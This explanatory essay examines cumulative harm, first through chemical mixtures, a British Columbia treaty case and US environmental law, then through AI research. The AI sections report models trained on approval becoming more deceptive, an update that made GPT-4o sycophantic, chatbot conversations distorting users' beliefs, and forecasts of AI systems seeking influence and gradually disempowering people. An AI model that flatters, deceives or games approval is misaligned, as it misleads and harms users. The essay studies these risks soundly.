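Effects are additive if the total equals the sum of the parts, as with cleared land, which is easy to add up. Many pressures combine in other ways. The total can be larger than the sum, as when someone takes sedatives with alcohol, or smaller, as when a second road is built beside one that has already driven most of the animals away. There may also be a threshold, as when fish survive a gradual fall in a river's oxygen until there is too little for them to breathe.

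For chemicals that act in similar ways, toxicologists often use a sum called the hazard index:

HI = E₁/L₁ + E₂/L₂ + … + Eₙ/Lₙ

Each E is a person's exposure to one chemical, and each L is the level considered safe for that chemical alone. If eight chemicals are each at 20 per cent of their safe levels, the index is 1.6. A result above 1 is a reason to look more closely at the mixture, even if every chemical in it would pass a separate test. People won't necessarily become ill, because safe levels usually include a wide margin. The same formula applies to the forty permits. Each uses 1/25 of the allowed loss, so their index is also 1.6.

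Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested whether doses with no detectable effect alone could have a clear effect together. They used eight chemicals that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They tested these on yeast genetically altered to respond to oestrogen. They mixed the chemicals in proportion to their potency, so that none would dominate, and kept each well below both the highest concentration with no observed effect and the concentration that produces 1 per cent of the maximum effect. The mixture still had a substantial effect.

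They also compared four ways of predicting the mixture's effect. Concentration addition and a simplified version of it worked. Concentration addition treats each chemical as if it were a weaker or stronger dose of the same substance, so it adds the doses, adjusted for potency, and then works out the effect. The other two methods combine the chemicals' separate effects, either by adding them or by treating them like the chances of independent events, and both clearly underestimated the mixture's effect.

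An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose a dose *d* of any one of eight chemicals produces a fraction *d*²/(1 + *d*²) of the maximum effect, so that a dose of 1 produces half of it. A dose of 0.1 produces about 1 per cent, which an experiment could easily miss. Adding the effects of eight such doses gives about 8 per cent, but adding the doses first gives 0.8, which produces an effect of 39 per cent. The totals differ because the response rises faster than the dose when doses are small, not because the chemicals make one another more potent.

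An effect too small to detect may still exist, as with Parfit's torturers. Rajapakse, Silva and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Combining Xenoestrogens at Levels below Individual No-Observed-Effect Concentrations*, note that people had used the low potency of xenoestrogens to argue that each one poses a negligible risk. Even if that is true, the risk from a mixture of them could be more than negligible.

An experiment on yeast cannot show that ordinary exposure harms people, but the additive rule has held up in other tests. A project for Britain's Food Standards Agency examined more than 50 mixtures of up to 31 chemicals and found that the rule, known as concentration addition, could generally predict the effect of mixtures with more than ten active ingredients. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Anti-androgenic chemicals as a class of related substances with cumulative toxicological effects* (2022),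 an advocacy group's summary, describes a later study of 15 chemicals that interfere with male hormones. The dose of each chemical was below the highest at which no harm had been observed. All six kinds of harm the researchers looked for appeared even when they halved the doses, and one appeared when they diluted the mixture fifteenfold.

### Yahey v. British Columbia

In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), a judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia had to decide how thousands of permits had affected a territory about the size of Switzerland. The case was brought by the Blueberry River First Nations, an Indigenous community in the north-east of the province whose ancestors joined Treaty 8 with the Crown in 1900. The treaty protected their rights to hunt, fish and trap, but let the government "take up" land for settlement, mining, logging and other purposes. Earlier cases about such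 rights had concerned a single project or a particular law. The community argued that the government's decisions had together broken the treaty, even though no single decision had.

The community's claim covered 38,000 square kilometres. By 2016, according to The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, companies had cut more than 110,000 kilometres of roads, pipelines, power lines and seismic survey lines across it. An atlas built almost entirely from the province's own data showed that 73 per cent of the area was within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance. A newer dataset showed 85 per cent in 2018, partly because it also counted features such as trails and towns. Within 500 metres, the figures were 84 and 91 per cent.

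These percentages count all land within 250 metres of a disturbance, so they do not mean that companies had cleared most of the land. A square clearing of one hectare puts about 31 hectares within that distance. The province objected that the data overstated the damage, since not every disturbance affects wildlife and people can still hunt where loggers have felled the trees. Justice Emily Burke accepted the figures as reliable but also relied on other evidence. Moose and caribou had declined. Under federal guidance, at least 65 per cent of a caribou herd's range should be undisturbed, which would give the herd a 60 per cent chance of sustaining itself. Government reports from 2009 and 2010 suggested that 79 to 93 per cent of one herd's range within the claim area was already disturbed. Members of the community said that they had to travel further to hunt, that they could no longer drink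 from some creeks, and that loggers had almost entirely cleared a family trapline.

Much of the case was about the baseline. The province said it would have infringed the treaty only if it had taken so much land that "no meaningful right" remained, and it listed occasions when members still hunted, trapped and fished. Blueberry's lawyers called this "counting up from nothing". When the chief said that forestry, oil and gas had ended the peaceful enjoyment of 80 per cent of his family's trapline area, the province replied that 20 per cent was left.

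Burke started from the promise in the treaty instead, and considered whether the community's rights, as part of its way of life, had significantly diminished. One of her reasons was that a court could do little to help people if they had to wait until they had lost their rights before they could sue. She found that the "tipping point" had already come.

### No one to tell

The province could not show that it had a way to stop this. One ministry sold companies the right to seek oil and gas in an area and largely left the Oil and Gas Commission to protect treaty rights when issuing permits. The commission took the sale as a sign that the government considered the area suitable for development. It had never refused a permit because of cumulative effects on Blueberry's rights, and its staff believed they would need approval from a higher authority to do so. Its main tool for assessing cumulative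 effects covered four of nine planned values. If a project exceeded one of the tool's triggers, the company only had to provide more information.

Forestry had the same gap. The Chief Forester, who set the yearly limit on logging, had no general power to deal with cumulative effects and referred Blueberry's concerns to district staff, who thought they had no such power either. The staff looked after particular sites, by moving the edge of a logging block or protecting a cabin, while the wider plans covered areas so large that heavy logging around the community was not noticeable.

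Even the fourth step, listing the pressures, was difficult. Departments kept separate records, so anyone counting the region's roads could not be sure they had found every dataset or counted each road only once. Consultants took a year to combine the data. Yet a former member of the Forest Practices Board, a provincial watchdog, testified that assessing cumulative effects was quite simple. The harder problem, as the board had warned in 2011, was that anyone who found that the total effect was harmful had "no one to tell".

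In 2016 the province approved a procedure similar to the first five steps above. It chose four goods to assess throughout the province: forest biodiversity, aquatic ecosystems, grizzly bears and moose. By the summer of 2020 it had finished only the grizzly bear assessment, which a senior forestry official had found hard to use. The procedure also had no sixth step. When a lawyer asked whether it had set any thresholds for acceptable change by 2014, the official who had developed it said that it never does.

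The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, reports in *Agreement with BC aside, 1000s of gas wells await Blueberry River* that the energy company Petronas received approval for about four multi-well sites a year in the seven years before the case. It received approval for 35 in 2016, while the case was before the court, and 73 in 2017.

Burke ruled in June 2021 that the province had breached the treaty without justification. She declared that it could no longer authorise activities that broke the treaty's promises or unjustifiably infringed Blueberry's rights, but suspended this declaration for six months so that the two sides could negotiate. They had to agree on enforceable ways to assess and manage cumulative effects. She did not set a numerical limit herself. The Government of British Columbia (2021) decided not to appeal.

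### After the ruling

The two sides signed an agreement in January 2023. According to the energy news site BOE Report (2023), the agreement let oil and gas companies disturb at most 750 hectares of new land a year and protected more than 650,000 hectares from resource development. It did not limit how much gas they could produce, or what they could do on land they had already disturbed. The Government of British Columbia's *Blueberry River First Nations Implementation Agreement Regulation* (2023) then barred the BC Energy Regulator from issuing permits above the limit. The regulator counts the land when it issues a permit, not when construction starts, so it can't approve far more than the limit while companies wait to build.

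The annual limit of 750 hectares slows the growth of the total but doesn't cap it. That area is about 0.02 per cent of the claim area, but disturbing a hectare of undisturbed forest can do much more damage than disturbing one beside an existing road. The agreement therefore also set lower limits for particular areas. The officials intended the scheme as a stopgap until they had more detailed plans.

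One of those plans, the Gundy plan, has led to another lawsuit. The Government of British Columbia (2024) announced it for an area of nearly 53,000 hectares, where it replaced the general limit. Blueberry sued in July 2024, as Duncanson, Sutherland and Chan (2024) report in *Les Premières Nations de la rivière Blueberry poursuivent la Colombie-Britannique*. The Blueberry River First Nations (2025) say the plan left a critical cultural area open to "potentially unlimited development", and that most of their council never approved it.

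Development has continued since the ruling, and the community has not asked for it to end. In March 2025 its council exempted six Petronas permits in the Gundy area from the limit and refused to exempt two others. The regulator reports that it decided 1,238 oil and gas applications in the claim area in the two years after the agreement. Blueberry opposed 14 of them, and the regulator approved 13 of those. These figures can't show whether the total harm has fallen, because they don't include the projects' size or location.

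In May 2026 the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced $283 million over ten years for seven Treaty 8 nations to restore land and support their cultures. By the province's definition, a road or seismic line takes 35 years to recover on higher ground and at least 100 years on low ground.

Challenging one small permit remains difficult. *No Standing Without Specifics* (Ignasiak, McDonough and Lazurko, 2026) describes a case that the Alberta Court of Appeal decided in June 2026. The Fort McMurray 468 First Nation had tried to appeal approvals for a 1.08-hectare oilfield waste site about eight kilometres from its most populous reserve. The regulator refused to hear the appeal because it found the evidence too general to show that members used land near the site, and the court agreed. Asking objectors to show some connection to a permit is reasonable, but that connection is hard to show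 when the harm comes from a thousand permits combined.

### The American definition

US law once required federal agencies to look for this kind of harm. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires them to study the environmental effects of major actions before deciding whether to take them. In 1976 the US Supreme Court said that if several pending proposals would have a cumulative impact on a region, an agency must consider them together.

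In its 1978 regulations, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, defined a cumulative impact as the impact of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever took them. Such an impact could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". Under the same regulations, agencies could not make an action count as insignificant by breaking it into small parts.

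The first Trump administration removed the definition in 2020 as part of an effort to shorten and simplify reviews. The Biden administration restored it in 2022. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order that required the council to issue binding regulations. The council then withdrew all its regulations under the act, effective April 2025, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026.

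The act itself is still in force, but agencies now apply it through their own procedures. Since a 2023 amendment, the act has required agencies to study the "reasonably foreseeable" effects of a proposed action, but it does not mention cumulative effects. In February 2025, the council advised agencies to study foreseeable effects whether or not they are called cumulative. An agency can therefore still add up the effects of many permits, but no government-wide regulation requires it to. Some states, including California, have their own laws that require agencies to do so.

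In May 2025 the Supreme Court also made it harder to challenge an agency for leaving effects out of an environmental study. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal Surface Transportation Board had written a report of more than 3,600 pages on the railway's effects, but a lower court ruled that the board should also have examined the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage. All eight justices who took part disagreed. Five said that courts should defer substantially to agencies on how much a study must cover, and that the board did not have to study the effects of projects separate in time or place. The other three reached the same result on the narrower ground that the board could not have rejected the railway because of harm from drilling and refining.

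There is a good case for some limit of this kind, because almost any project affects others, and a review with no clear boundary can delay a useful railway or wind farm for years. The decision also doesn't stop an agency from studying more than it has to. But each agency may now leave out whatever another agency regulates, and British Columbia's permits accumulated in that kind of gap.

Restoring the 1978 definition would not by itself prevent cumulative harm, because the act has always required agencies to study harm but not to prevent it. An agency could find that its permits had used up 40 per cent of a habitat, publish the figure, and then approve further loss unless another law stopped it.

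## Is there evidence of this kind of harm from AI systems?

The roads and wells that British Columbia permitted could be mapped. The harms that people fear from AI systems are often harder to see, because they involve changes in what people believe and how they make decisions. Researchers have looked for these harms in experiments and in records of real conversations. Others have made predictions about whole societies that go well beyond what anyone has measured.

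### Training a model to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train AI systems to compete for an audience's approval. The title refers to Alexander's essay about competitors who sacrifice other values to get ahead. El and Zou had small versions of two language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

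For each product, candidate or article, a language model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people with different life stories, played by another language model, read both and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the majority's choices. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments. A third language model then checked messages about 1,024 new items for false or harmful content.

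El and Zou report that a 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In the election task, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. Deception and disinformation rose even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

The 6.3 per cent increase in sales means that the trained model's pitch beat the untrained model's in 56.3 per cent of comparisons, and nobody bought anything or voted. The sales and election figures combine results from different training runs, and the run with the 6.3 per cent gain in sales increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. The table shows gains and harms from the same runs, all of which used text feedback.

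| Task | Model | Comparisons won after training | False or misleading messages before | False or misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9 per cent | 2.3 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0 per cent | 5.7 per cent | 7.2 per cent |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9 per cent | 5.1 per cent | 6.4 per cent |
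| Social media | Qwen | 57.5 per cent | 1.7 per cent | 4.8 per cent |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4 per cent | 7.8 per cent | 5.5 per cent |

The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to about 49 out of 1,024. In one example, a trained model raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The sales result is much weaker. El and Zou checked Llama's pitches three times, and two of the checks each flagged 26 pitches both before and after training. The whole 14 per cent increase comes from the other check, which flagged 18 before and 28 after. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more often. But problems increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, so the overall pattern is probably not due to chance.

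### What a simulated audience can show

A simulated audience lets researchers make thousands of comparisons cheaply and check every message against the facts. El and Zou's experiment shows that training a model on approval can make it less truthful when the training doesn't reward truth. The theorem on omitted attributes predicts this if false claims are sometimes more appealing than true ones.

The experiment can't show how much deception real customers would tolerate. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they had no way to punish a false claim about what a phone case was made of. Someone who bought a real case could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented details and so reduce the problem.

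El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent. The figure in the simulation was very close, at 55.9 per cent, so the simulated customers seem to predict people's first impressions of a sales pitch well. But the participants didn't buy or use the products, and El and Zou didn't run a similar test for elections or social media.

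The results also depend on how the researchers describe the audience. When El and Zou gave the simulated people an age, sex, education and income instead of a life story, misleading sales pitches still increased by 18 per cent on average, and populist rhetoric by 19 per cent. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by about 6 per cent. Because the effect on election disinformation disappeared when the audience was described differently, it is a poor guide to what would happen in a real election.

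### An update that flattered people

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a real product. An update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them even when it shouldn't. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

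OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, and people may well give a thumbs-up to answers that merely please them. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main training signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI launched it because users in trials rated it well.

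At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even a slight push towards rash decisions could therefore have affected many people, although the number of users doesn't measure how many were harmed.

OpenAI's update that made its model more flattering is good evidence that optimising for approval can make a product worse in ways its maker doesn't want. It is weaker evidence of gradual harm, because the change was sudden enough for users to notice and complain within days. If OpenAI had spread the change over fifty updates, users might not have complained about any of them.

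### Rare problems in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary use of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using other Claude models to classify them without exposing users' private messages.

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that might give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgements with the chatbot's, or lead users to hand over important personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by agreeing that the government was plotting against them. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with this problem.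 This assumes that other chatbots have the same rate as Claude, but the researchers expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

These figures measure potential harm. Sharma and colleagues compare it to a doctor's power over a patient, which could be harmful but usually isn't if the doctor acts in the patient's interests. To find actual harm, they looked for evidence in the conversations, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions that went against the user's values in 0.018 per cent. Some users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and ended relationships because of them.

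Sharma and colleagues think actual harm is probably more common than their figures show, because many people never go back to tell a chatbot that its advice turned out badly. But false alarms could also have made the figures too high. In a validation test, over 95 per cent of the classifications were within one severity level of a human's rating, so some "severe" cases may have been only moderate. If the classifier wrongly labelled just one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent.

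Much of this harm is concentrated. A person who loses a relationship over an imaginary conspiracy has suffered a serious loss, even if such cases are rare. The risk was also concentrated in certain subjects. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they could not tell whether small effects built up in the same person over months.

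### Why approval is a poor safeguard

Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when people had acted against their own values, probably because many of them regretted it. Users may therefore rate harmful conversations highly unless they recognise the harm.

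This would be a serious problem if companies trained their models only to earn more approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a more typical training signal, a "preference model" that scores answers on how helpful, honest and harmless they are. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more answers optimises harder for the preference model's score, but it barely changed the share of harmful answers. So a training signal based partly on human preferences does not necessarily make this problem worse, but this one did little to reduce it.

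Among conversations that users rated, the share with potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Chatbots may have become worse, people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with them, or different kinds of people may have started to leave ratings.

### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Only an experiment that follows the same people can show whether repeated use changes them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to discuss personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks.

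People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally well understood by them. But people who used the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

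Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to directly measuring diffuse harm from AI. A difference of 0.19 points would result if about one person in five gave a rating one point lower and everyone else's stayed the same. Few people would notice a change that small in their own lives, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users.

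Competition between companies might also encourage sycophancy. In another of their experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three kinds of chatbot without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

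The three-week result warrants caution for several reasons. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the study's main outcomes. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which people were considering something unwise, which made agreeing with them especially likely to do harm. The 0.19-point difference is between two chatbots, so it doesn't show whether people would be more satisfied without a chatbot. Nobody knows whether the effect would grow, fade or stay the same over several years.

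Other results are mixed. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites a four-week trial in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. The paper also cites research in which AI companions temporarily made people less lonely.

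### From conversations to whole societies

None of these studies shows people losing control of their economies or governments. That is a forecast, and an influential early version is *What failure looks like*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019). He thought an AI catastrophe probably wouldn't look like a powerful, malicious machine suddenly taking over. The paper's first part predicts that machine learning will make us better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a catastrophe slowly. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and such a system might do well by discouraging victims from going to the police. The second part predicts that training could produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and that these could eventually cause abrupt breakdowns.

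Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who applied the boiling frog story to AI, later distinguished "decisive" risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from "accumulative" ones. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises her main scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken society. Each harm is much less severe than a catastrophe, but together they leave society less able to recover from a shock, until it collapses like an aircraft that has lost too many rivets.

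### When a state no longer needs its citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how people could lose influence without any AI system trying to seize power. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people's work. If AI systems replace that work, the institutions no longer depend on people, and people's ability to steer them weakens. People's interests would then be as vulnerable as playtime would be at the score-maximising school if play stopped improving test scores.

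Kulveit and colleagues explain this through a government's dependence on taxes. Suppose a government collects £90 billion a year in taxes on wages, and that spending another £2 billion a year on schools would eventually raise wages by 3 per cent. The extra spending would then bring in £2.7 billion a year, more than it costs. If AI systems later do most of the work and taxes on wages raise only £10 billion, the same 3 per cent rise would bring in £300 million. The government could still afford good schools by taxing AI companies, but it would no longer have a financial reason to provide them.

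Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which depend on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens' consent less. The comparison supports the theory only up to a point. Norway earns a lot from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found the oil. Democracies also support many people who no longer work, such as pensioners, partly because those people vote.

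But the theory doesn't rely on taxes alone, because governments also need people to serve as police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated security forces might not refuse, and better surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. AI systems could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for most citizens to understand or challenge. Voters would still have the right to remove the government, but might find that right harder to use.

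Companies and governments might allow this even if nobody wanted the result. A firm that insists on human supervision could lose business to one that doesn't. Governments could regulate the firms, but they could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

People might also become richer while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Rising incomes could hide the first kind, because income does not measure influence.

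The measured evidence so far is much more limited. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received around 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, through many waves of automation. They predict that this share will fall towards zero as AI systems become able to do almost all human work. A large, lasting fall would support part of the theory, but we would still need separate evidence that governments had become less responsive to their citizens.

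### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues treat society as too passive. He argues that they include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would limit them. People who lose their jobs or their freedom may strike, protest, vote for restrictions or turn to violence. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Countries also have different laws and institutions, so he doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere.

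Predictions of disaster could help prevent it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people cause because they *expect* AI to transform the world. They might restrict AI before it does what they fear.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days after users complained, which is a small example of corrective feedback. The correction was easy because the problem was obvious and OpenAI could restore the earlier version. People trying to resist a slow loss of influence would face the difficulties Olson described.

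Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance but doubt it would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that suppressing an uprising could strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before people revolted. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that people would stop it in time.

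### Testing the whole history

Safety tests could miss gradual harm even if it were already common. Li and colleagues argue that developers pay too much attention to dramatic disasters and single bad answers, and too little to harm that builds up over long use. In their example, someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, but the replies together might make it harder for the person to consider other explanations.

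A simple calculation shows how this could escape notice. Suppose someone starts out 50 per cent sure that a colleague is hostile, and each reply multiplies the odds by 1.1. One reply raises their confidence to about 52 per cent, which a reviewer would probably consider harmless. Thirty replies raise it to about 95 per cent. If half of those replies instead divided the odds by 1.1, the person would end up back at 50 per cent, so a reviewer would need to see the whole history to tell the two cases apart.

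Li and colleagues therefore want developers to test long series of conversations, varying the order of topics, the gaps between sessions and what the chatbot remembers. Simulated users could help reveal how a chatbot behaves over time, but only studies of real people could show that it harms them. Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown such harm, and they note that a long series of conversations can also help someone learn or cope with a difficult period.

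Such tests would be expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the product's role, so that a personal adviser with a long memory would be tested much more than a single-task tool. Monitoring real users would also mean keeping records of their most private conversations, and a company could do harm by using those records for something else.

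## What can limit the damage, and at what cost?

Longer tests would help developers find gradual harm but would not prevent it. The argument that small trades can add up to a large loss has four premises, and each suggests a remedy. If the objective leaves out too much, people can change it. If the optimiser trades away whatever the objective leaves out, they can penalise it for side effects or put some goods out of its reach. If it never stops searching, they can make it search less. If each trade is too small for anyone to stop, they can limit the total.

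### Changing the objective

The simplest remedy is to measure more. In the earlier example with 100 goods, an optimiser that measures two of them ends with a total value of about 14 out of a possible 100. Measuring 25 goods would raise the total to 50, and measuring 90 would raise it to about 95. But the goods it doesn't measure still fall to zero, so 95 is a good result only if people can do without the other ten. English hospitals had about fifty kinds of target, but none for the follow-up appointments that the eye clinic delayed.

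Somebody also has to decide how much each measure counts. Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that this becomes difficult in principle as well as in practice when people have several goals that they can't reduce to one another. A road office could convert each felled tree into minutes of travel time, but residents would disagree about the rate.

People could measure whatever is scarcest now and change the measure later, rather than measuring everything at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that a person inspects the world at regular intervals and then keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimiser off. At each review, the person chooses to measure the goods that would benefit most from a little more of the shared budget. They prove that outcomes keep improving if the reviews are frequent enough.

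How often reviews are needed depends on how fast the optimiser works. In the version of the hundred-goods example where two neglected goods start at zero, the first review would have to come before those goods reach level 2, because by then the whole gain has been lost. An optimiser that worked ten times as fast would need reviews ten times as often.

For this to work, the person doing the reviews must know which goods matter most at the moment and how much each is worth. They also need an optimiser that doesn't waste resources, and they must keep the power to change its objective. The guarantee fails when too many goods are equally scarce. If three goods tie and the person can measure only two, the optimiser may take resources from the third.

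In the model, people can't write down everything they value, but they can still tell which goods are running short. That assumption seems reasonable for a sudden shortage of hospital beds, but less so for a slow loss of quiet, which residents may not notice until long after the review that should have caught it. Institutions can also be slow to replace a measure they know is bad, because staff have learned to use it and some people benefit from it.

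### Charging for side effects

Another approach keeps the objective and adds a charge for disturbing anything else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave simulated AI agents a total reward of this form at each step:

task reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, an agent crossing a room would walk around a vase, because breaking it would save little time. An agent making an omelette would still break eggs, because the omelette is worth the penalty.

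Choosing the baseline is hard. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. In a simulated sushi restaurant, some agents took a dish off the conveyor belt and so stopped a customer from eating it. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. Some agents rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward and then put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

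One way to measure an action's side effects is by how many other states it puts out of reach, so breaking a hundred vases counts as a larger side effect than breaking one. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measured how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Spilling paint on a factory floor, for example, interferes with many things that someone might later want to do there. The other goals don't have to be ones that people care about, and in small simulated worlds five random goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) found that a single random goal helped an agent avoid many side effects in larger worlds, though the agent performed modestly worse on its task.

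These results are encouraging, but a penalty can cover only effects included in the agent's description of the world. If nobody recorded noise, the agent would receive no penalty for making a street louder.

Penalising each action separately can also miss large cumulative damage. If the baseline is updated after every action, any damage that the penalty misses at first becomes part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a moving belt. The vase is still whole when the penalty for that action is calculated, and by the time it breaks, the baseline includes a broken vase too. They address this by simulating what would happen next, but the simulation would have to be very long to capture the effects of a road that leads people to buy more cars over twenty years.

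A fixed penalty can also become too low as the harm grows. In the earlier example with ten parks, a charge of £2 million would be right for the first park. If the charge stayed the same for each park, the office would still destroy all ten, because each widening saves £3 million. It would pay £20 million in total for £60 million of damage.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe a different failure, in which an AI system running a chemical plant is penalised for each kilogram of waste, whatever the waste is. The system may therefore choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. A stronger penalty wouldn't help, because the system would either keep producing poison or shut the plant down. The designers need to say which side effects are bad, so they again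 face the problem of listing what people value. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could instead prompt the system to ask a person what to do, which seems sensible given how crude the penalty is.

### Putting some goods out of reach

Unlike a penalty, which a large enough gain can outweigh, a side constraint forbids the harm however large the gain. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the idea in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to explain what rights are. A government that only tried to minimise violations of rights might punish an innocent person to stop a mob from killing several others, which it may not do if rights are side constraints.

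In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, constraints can prevent the damage completely. If the optimiser has to leave every unmeasured good unchanged, it can change only the measured goods. Any improvement in the proxy is then a real improvement, provided the proxy values the measured goods as people do.

Combining constraints with regular reviews works even better. At each review, a person picks the goods that most and least need resources, and the optimiser may trade only among these. In the model, repeating this leads to the best possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an optimiser preserve a large and unknown set of goods.

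Constraints can also be too rigid. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a rule against making the starting state unreachable would stop an agent from making an omelette.

Diffuse harm is especially hard to limit with rights. If every resident had an absolute right not to hear more traffic, one person could block any new road or bus route. If the right didn't cover very small increases, a thousand of them could be allowed. Nozick saw that forbidding every risky act would forbid too much, and he allowed people to impose some risks on others if they paid compensation. But someone then has to put a value on a slight increase in noise, which the road office was not doing.

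Boundaries can also protect people's freedom to make choices that are not optimal under any objective. Someone who owns a garden can leave it wild even if the land would be more valuable as a car park. If they could keep the garden only while that was the best use of the land, ownership would give them little freedom. The same freedom lets people waste things, and it can protect those who already have a lot. Similarly, an official with wide discretion may use it to be merciful or to do favours for friends.

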